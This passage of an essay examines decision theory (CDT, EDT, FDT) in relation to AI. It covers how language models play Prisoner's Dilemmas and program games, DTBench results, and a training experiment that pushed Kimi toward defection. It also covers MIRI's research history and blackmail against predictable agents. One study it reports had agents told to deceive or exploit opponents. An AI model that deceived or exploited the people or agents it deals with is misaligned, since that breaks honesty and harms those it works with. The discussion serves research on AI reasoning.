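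Other models treated the score as the probability b that the opponent would make the same choice, and usually assumed the opponent would otherwise defect. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is then worth 2b − (1 − b), or 3b − 1, and defecting is worth 0, so cooperation is better if b is above one-third. In a few cases, a model assumed the opponent would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth 3(1 − b), and cooperation is better only if b is above two-thirds.

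Kundu and colleagues use this reasoning to define a "similarity equilibrium". Suppose all the players use the same strategy, and each expects that if they switched to another, every other player would make the same switch with probability b. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if nobody then expects to gain by switching. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for them all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who switches from cooperation to defection expects 3(1 − b), which is no more than the 2 they would get by continuing to cooperate if b is at least one-third.

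A defender of CDT would reply that one player's switch doesn't cause the other's, however similar the players are. Some results also suggest that the models were not simply calculating. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. When the researchers later based scores on real benchmarks, the choice of benchmark made little or no difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

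Scores based on past answers can also miss deviations. Two models could agree on 95% of a benchmark's questions even though one of them defects whenever it plays this game.

### Language models that write programs

Language models can also play program games directly, because they can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first showed 12 models the code of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. This resembles the predictor's task in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the models had to predict how a program would respond to one specified situation.

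The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 87.6% of the programs right. It still got 84.2% right after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. The models did worse on programs that use randomness. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The researchers then had one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, write programs for both players. In each of ten stages, it could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing a new one. The programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever their opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others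 to use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Agents of every type generally scored highest against the cooperative ones, which were moderately exploited. In simulated populations, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could prevail in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is only weak evidence about program equilibrium. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on the opponent's past moves, as tit for tat does. Repeated play can support that kind of cooperation even if the programs never read each other's code. The study also did not use formal verification, so it did not test whether language models could cooperate by FairBot's method.

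### Which decision theory models favour

A model's opinions about decision theory may not match its behaviour in a game. The main test of those opinions is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, and a second specialist checked the answers. The test grew out of a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024.

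Of these questions, 407 have a correct answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, including whether to one-box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions with correct answers right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the scores. The best models therefore know what the theories recommend, and if they disagree with CDT, it is unlikely to be because they misunderstand it.

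In the 2024 work, models that scored better on the factual questions were more likely to favour EDT over CDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and both measures rose when a model did more computation before answering. The correlation is about 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, or newer models may have trained on more text by people who favour one-boxing.

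"EDT" may also be the wrong label. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

One of those 12 concerned a letter demanding $100 million. A perfect predictor sends it either when there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or when there is a scandal, which costs $150 million, and the recipient will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and Mythos 5 refused.

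None of these results establishes what a model would do if it saw a full box. Neither Epoch AI nor Anthropic gives a separate score for transparent boxes, and a model's agreement with EDT is a poor guide because EDT recommends taking both boxes in that version. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and found only two where ordinary EDT differs from both its updateless version and FDT. FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in the transparent problem, but Mythos 5 found that pattern in none of the 102 cases.

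There is more evidence about the original problem, though much of it is informal. In early 2026, seven leading models from different companies all said they would one-box. Two-boxing was the most popular answer among philosophers surveyed in 2020, at about 39%. The models' answers can depend on the wording. In one test, Fable 5 took both boxes with the default prompt, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

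Changing the prize shows that some models were not maximising expected winnings. If the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing earns about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010, so even EDT recommends two-boxing. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. One declined to answer, and the other four continued to one-box.

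### Training against copies

Training may push models towards CDT. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning does this because it often selects acts that cause high reward. In August 2026, researchers tested the idea by training Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players got 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each player was therefore choosing whether to lose 1 point so that the other would gain 2.

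For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The researchers graded each answer by its average score against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged those that fell below it. If k of the 16 answers cooperate, the average scores are:

- for a cooperator, −1 + 2(k − 1)/15
- for a defector, 2k/15

Defectors score 17/15, or about 1.13 points, more than cooperators for any value of k. With eight of each, cooperators average −0.07 and defectors 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common until every answer defects and scores 0, although all 16 would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated. The grading compares answers only within a group, so it never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors. Bell and colleagues' learner fails in a similar way.

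The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Before training, it had mostly chosen FDT or related theories when it rejected CDT. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and only two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

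The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games like these. Ordinary training with several agents might have a similar but probably weaker and noisier effect, and developers might easily override it with other training. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be in practice.

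## Whether this is a reason to study decision theory

The practical reason to study decision theory is that AI agents will deal with predictors, and developers need to build agents that choose well when they do. Training can push a model towards CDT, as it did with Kimi, so developers may want to know which theory a model should follow. The theoretical reason is that CDT and EDT give strange answers in problems like the transparent Newcomb problem, which suggests a gap in our understanding of reasoning. That gap could lead people to build AI badly in ways that have nothing to do with predictors.

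The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind FDT, relied mainly on the theoretical reason. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that its researchers studied decision theory because they were confused about counterfactuals (what would have happened if an agent had acted differently), updatelessness and coordination. They thought this confusion revealed "a lot of holes or anomalies in our current best understanding" of good reasoning. Bensinger added that they were not trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". In another exchange, he said the main worry had never been that people might believe in CDT and build it into an AI.

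Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders, tried to spell out why such confusion would be dangerous. After more than 100 hours of work on detailed versions of the argument, Dewey and colleagues settled in 2017 for a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
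3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So designers need such an account first.

This argument doesn't depend on an AI meeting a predictor, but it is hard to test because it doesn't specify a mistake that a better decision theory would prevent.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, gave a broader list of purposes in *On the purposes of decision theory research*. Dai hopes the research will help explain the nature of rationality and philosophy, as well as puzzles such as free will and how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out. It might also put human rationality on firmer foundations. The only purpose close to the practical reason is that the research might show how flawed decision procedures could make an AI unsafe.

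Dai does not expect human researchers to settle decision theory. Any theory they devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, so a superintelligent AI would have to be able to find and fix such flaws itself. One reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to do this without first checking that the AI had no flaws. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw to check against.

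### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). From 2013 this research centred on Agent Foundations, its programme on how ideal agents should reason and decide. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI concentrated on more engineering-heavy work. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priority. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development.

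The Agent Foundations team left that June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that Demski had been out of a job for over a month. At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research, but MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes the organization's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and the need for a global halt.

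MIRI changed course because time seemed short, which doesn't show that the theoretical reason was wrong. One employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. But in a July 2026 comment on the essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai wrote that progress in decision theory had largely stalled, though Dai had expected it to be fairly rapid. Researchers have kept proving theorems about program games, but these don't establish which decision theory is right.

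### Binding the agent in advance

Defenders of CDT can answer the practical reason for studying decision theory without a new theory. A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor will commit in advance to leaving the $1,000, because committing causes the predictor to fill the box. Its designer can also write that policy into the code, just as a designer who follows CDT would submit FairBot.

In July 2026, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, turned the idea into a general rule called "commitment theory". The agent resolves now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It then acts as an FDT agent would, but nobody has to call each act rational. When it leaves visible money behind, it is cooperating with its past self. Research is still needed to work out exactly what the commitment covers. The contributor says that updateless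 theorists have in effect been doing this all along.

Soares replies that a CDT agent cannot commit retroactively. Suppose the predictor reads an agent's code on Monday and fills or empties the box that day, and the agent first hears about the boxes on Tuesday. The agent could still bind itself to leave the $1,000. But under CDT this would gain nothing, since the contents can no longer change, and it would cost $1,000 if the box is full. So the agent doesn't bind itself, and the predictor could foresee that on Monday. The agent would have bound itself if it had heard about the boxes on Sunday.

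An agent could instead follow the rule "act as I would have bound myself to act", but Soares points out that this is no longer CDT. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would choose an odder rule. Bensinger imagines one that rewrites itself at age 20. It then cooperates with people who came to think like it over the following summer, but not with people who think like it because they grew up together, even though the timing makes no difference to how similar they are.

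Twelve days after proposing commitment theory, the same contributor described a case the theory doesn't cover. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, someone blackmails a newly created AI before it has had time to commit to anything.

The AI faces this problem, but its designer may not, because the designer could have made the AI refuse before anyone could read its code. The designer would be too late only if the predictor based its prediction on something older than the design, such as an earlier model or the designer's known habits. Committing early seems to be enough in most of the cases a developer is likely to care about. This weakens the practical reason for a new theory much more than the theoretical one.

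### The best act and the best agent to build

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he accepts that people who leave the $1,000 usually end up with a million but holds, in line with CDT, that leaving it is irrational.

According to Schwarz, claims that FDT agents do better confuse two questions: which act is best for an agent already standing in front of the boxes, and which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent that will face a lifetime of problems. An engineer might sensibly build an agent that leaves the $1,000, even if leaving it is the wrong act once the agent faces the boxes.

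FDT need not be the engineer's best choice either, since someone might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would.

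A participant in a debate with Bensinger similarly distinguished CDT as a standard for judging acts from CDT as a procedure that an AI runs. Someone who accepts the standard can reject the procedure, so CDT and its rivals may recommend building much the same AI.

Bensinger replied that MIRI does care which decisions are right, and that it counts against CDT if agents who follow it should stop doing so. That may be a fair complaint about CDT as a theory of rationality, but it gives a developer little reason to wait for the dispute to be settled, since both sides would write the same policy into the code.

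The verdict is hardest to accept when the stakes are high. In a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, a nearly perfect predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box only if she expects the agent to take the right-hand one. Taking the right-hand box would leave the agent with a mess to clean up. The agent sees the bomb and will burn to death if it takes the left-hand box. FDT still recommends that box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill regards this as a fatal objection to FDT. Under commitment theory, the agent should also take the left-hand box, but as an act of loyalty to its past self and not as a rational choice.

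Schwarz also objects that FDT requires agents to suppose that a procedure gives an output it does not give, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would both be empty and contain a million. FDT needs some other way to reason about impossible suppositions, and Schwarz knows of no good one. This is a serious flaw in FDT as a finished theory, but it also supports the theoretical reason for studying decision theory, because it is a clear example of a problem nobody knows how to solve.

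*The End of Decision Theory* argues that decision theory should help explain what real people do, by describing how a certain kind of idealised agent decides, rather than give advice. We shouldn't imitate such agents, since much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us.

### Threats against predictable agents

An agent whose choices others can predict may attract threats as well as offers. A blackmailer has a reason to threaten a victim he expects to pay, but may not bother if he expects a refusal. One aim of MIRI's research was to find a decision theory that would make the agents who follow it unprofitable to threaten.

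Schwarz thinks refusing to pay a blackmailer can be insane. Suppose a victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once, and will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, the victim should not pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

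How good the blackmailer's forecasts are also matters. Suppose she makes the threat only if she expects payment, carries it out if the victim refuses, and forecasts correctly with probability p whatever the victim's policy. Let D be the sum she demands and L the loss if she carries out the threat. The average losses are then:

- for a victim who would pay, pD
- for a victim who would refuse, (1 − p)L

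Refusing is the better policy only if p is greater than L/(L + D). If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. If the blackmailer is less reliable, even an updateless agent should pay. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses a demand for $100 and suggests that FDT's advice can hold when the predictor is right only 60% of the time. By this calculation, refusing at that accuracy would be the better policy only if the threatened harm were as bad as losing less than $150.

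The essay also argues that the benefits of being a refuser cannot by themselves justify refusing once the threat has arrived. The newly created AI in its example needs some further belief about reality, such as that its choice affects other branches of reality, that refusing makes its present situation impossible, or that it may be an abstract computation the blackmailer consulted. The writer has some sympathy for such ideas but thinks defenders of FDT should state them openly. If the blackmailer ran a detailed simulation, the AI could simply reason that it might be the simulated copy.

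Schwarz would solve the problem by changing what agents care about. A proud CDT agent that would rather suffer than let a blackmailer win will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. Soares considers such changes an unsatisfactory hack, because adjusting the values of the outcomes can make CDT give any answer, and the hard part is knowing which answer to aim for. A taste for revenge could also be unwelcome in a powerful AI.

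For AI models, the dispute may matter less than it seems. The condition that the victim will never face a similar threat again rarely holds for them, because many instances share the same weights. A blackmailer could try threats on copies of a model until one worked, then use it on an instance that controlled something valuable. If one instance gives in, others can expect the same threat. A CDT agent that cares about the other instances, or about a goal they share, therefore has an ordinary causal reason to refuse.

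### Predictors who know no more than the agent

The practical reason to study decision theory depends largely on how much predictors know. In the 2021 *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Abram Demski, then at MIRI, argued that an EDT agent will eventually learn to two-box in the original Newcomb problem unless the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does.

Suppose an agent writes down its plan each morning, and the predictor fills the opaque box if the plan is to one-box. The agent usually follows its plan but sometimes changes its mind. After many rounds, it notices that the box's contents match the plan even on days when it acted differently. Once it knows the plan, it learns nothing more about the box from its act, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Statisticians would say the plan "screens off" the act from the prediction. The predictor in Bell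 and colleagues' version is in a similar position, because she knows the learner's probabilities but not which act it will pick.

If the predictor does know the agent's choice better than the agent does, Demski thinks that EDT agents will learn to one-box. CDT agents may too, because no experiment they could run would show that their choice had no effect on the box. Demski admits that this relies on contentious assumptions about how CDT agents learn about causes.

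One of Soares's critics gave the example of Paul Ekman, a psychologist who could predict people well but not perfectly. Changing your mind now won't affect what Ekman does if he fills the boxes after reading everything you have written about decision theory, but it might if he watches your face as you choose. The critic thought that CDT could handle both cases with an accurate model of causes. Soares agreed that building the right model is the hard part, but held that the connection between an agent and its exact copy is not causal.

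These arguments count against one-boxing as a response to weak predictors, and they fit Oesterheld's view that the theories rarely differ in practice. But having the right policy before the prediction is still an advantage. In the example above, an agent that writes "one-box" and sticks to it does better than one that writes "two-box". The same is true in the transparent problem, as long as the forecast tracks the policy. Some predictors may also have better information than the AI model they predict. For example, someone who has run the model many times on one question may estimate how often it gives each answer more accurately than the model can.

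### Whether the theory applies to real systems

In 2017, Dewey put the chance that MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design" would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%. This work included decision theory and research on how an ideal agent should learn and reason. Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an ideal agent to fix a real AI system or design a better one. The work also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Allowing for this, and for other research that might make the work unnecessary, Dewey put the chance that it would be very helpful at around 10%.

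Dewey was fairly sure that the decision theory was a very significant step forward as philosophy. But training AI to reason as people do, using human demonstrations and feedback, seemed to Dewey a better way to make AI safe.

A machine-learning researcher who replied to Bensinger had similar doubts. The researcher thought that the first powerful AI systems might not resemble MIRI's ideal reasoners, and that they might arrive before anyone had solved the theoretical problems. Developers could align those systems directly, then use them to help with the theory before building anything much more powerful. The researcher added that updateless decision theory was no help in understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Another reader answered that probability theory and game theory had helped people build such programs, and that a successful theory of agents might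 be equally useful. The researcher mainly doubted that such a theory would come in time.

The doubters were largely right about timing. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learned from human text and from rewards, and nobody derived them from a theory of ideal agents. AI has also begun to help with the theory, as the researcher expected, for example with the computer-checked proofs about program games. Soares and Yudkowsky came to share the doubts about timing, but not the confidence in aligning machine-learning systems directly, and MIRI responded by calling for a halt.

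Some of the research is now on existing models rather than ideal agents, as with DTBench and the Kimi experiment. Neither required deciding which decision theory is correct.
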